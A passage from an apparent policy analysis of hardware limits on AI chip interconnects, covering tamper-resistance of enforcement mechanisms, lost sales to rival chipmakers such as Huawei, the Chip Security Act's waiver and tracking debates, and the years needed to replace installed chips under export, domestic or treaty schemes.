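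Duplicate parts do not solve this problem. If the device locks whenever two processors disagree, either bloc can lock it by making its own processor disagree. If two limiters share a cable, the lower limit applies, so either bloc can set its own close to zero. These arrangements stop one side from secretly loosening the rules, but they make it easier for one side to shut everything down. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie consider it promising for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, but not to build the processors that enforce the rules, because deliberate flaws in the licensing system could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

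The earlier FlexHEG reports propose requiring several governments to sign each change, which would protect a treaty better but make the cap slower to tighten. In an export scheme, the United States would be unlikely to share its keys with buyers, so the most it could credibly offer is a minimum speed that later updates cannot reduce. In a domestic scheme, courts could review the regulator's decisions, which would probably be adequate protection where courts are independent.

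### Sales lost to rival chipmakers

Chip companies worry that customers will buy elsewhere. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), written by a former congressman, compares the three bills with a 1998 law that put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law and says it encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites with no American parts. He also says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

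Supporters of controls reply that China cannot make enough good chips to replace American ones. In MeriTalk's *Senators Consider Tougher Chip Controls to Halt China's AI Rise*, a senator cites the commerce secretary's statement that China could produce only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, compared with more than 10 million for the United States and its allies. Huawei's half-year figure is nearly three times the 200,000, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of chip. Chinese output still looks small beside the allied total, but their argument is weaker than it was a year ago.

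An interconnect limit's effect on sales depends on what it replaces. If Commerce let Nvidia sell capped chips to buyers who otherwise could not get any, Nvidia would gain customers. China may be such a market, since Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, despite $2.4 billion in sales of less advanced chips in the three months to October. If Commerce instead capped chips that customers can now buy without restrictions, some customers would switch to suppliers that had no cap. Buyers who only wanted to serve models would lose less than others, but they might still prefer uncapped chips in case their needs changed.

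The June text of the Chip Security Act includes a waiver provision that a law on link limits could copy. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and two other conditions were met, one of which concerns the supply of foreign chips without the required mechanisms. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed numerical justification.

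Manufacturers also argue that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia staff had told him they could track chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Legislators should probably be sceptical when an industry calls a rule infeasible. But Foster's account is about locating chips, so it provides little evidence about limiting the links between them, which is a harder problem.

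### The years needed to replace installed chips

If the limit required new chips, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that it would take roughly four to eight years for the old ones to stop mattering for frontier training. This delay matters more for some uses than others. An export condition applies to new shipments, so it can start with the first capped product, but it doesn't affect chips that buyers already have. A domestic licence or a voluntary pause could use limiters on network cards or outgoing cables, which work with existing accelerators.

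A treaty would face the biggest problem, because every participant would begin with a large stock of uncapped chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that countries register those chips and make sure nobody stockpiles them in secret data centres, though they think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. For its first several years, a treaty would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, registers and external limiters. Countries would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres before chips with built-in protections were available to reduce the need for visits.
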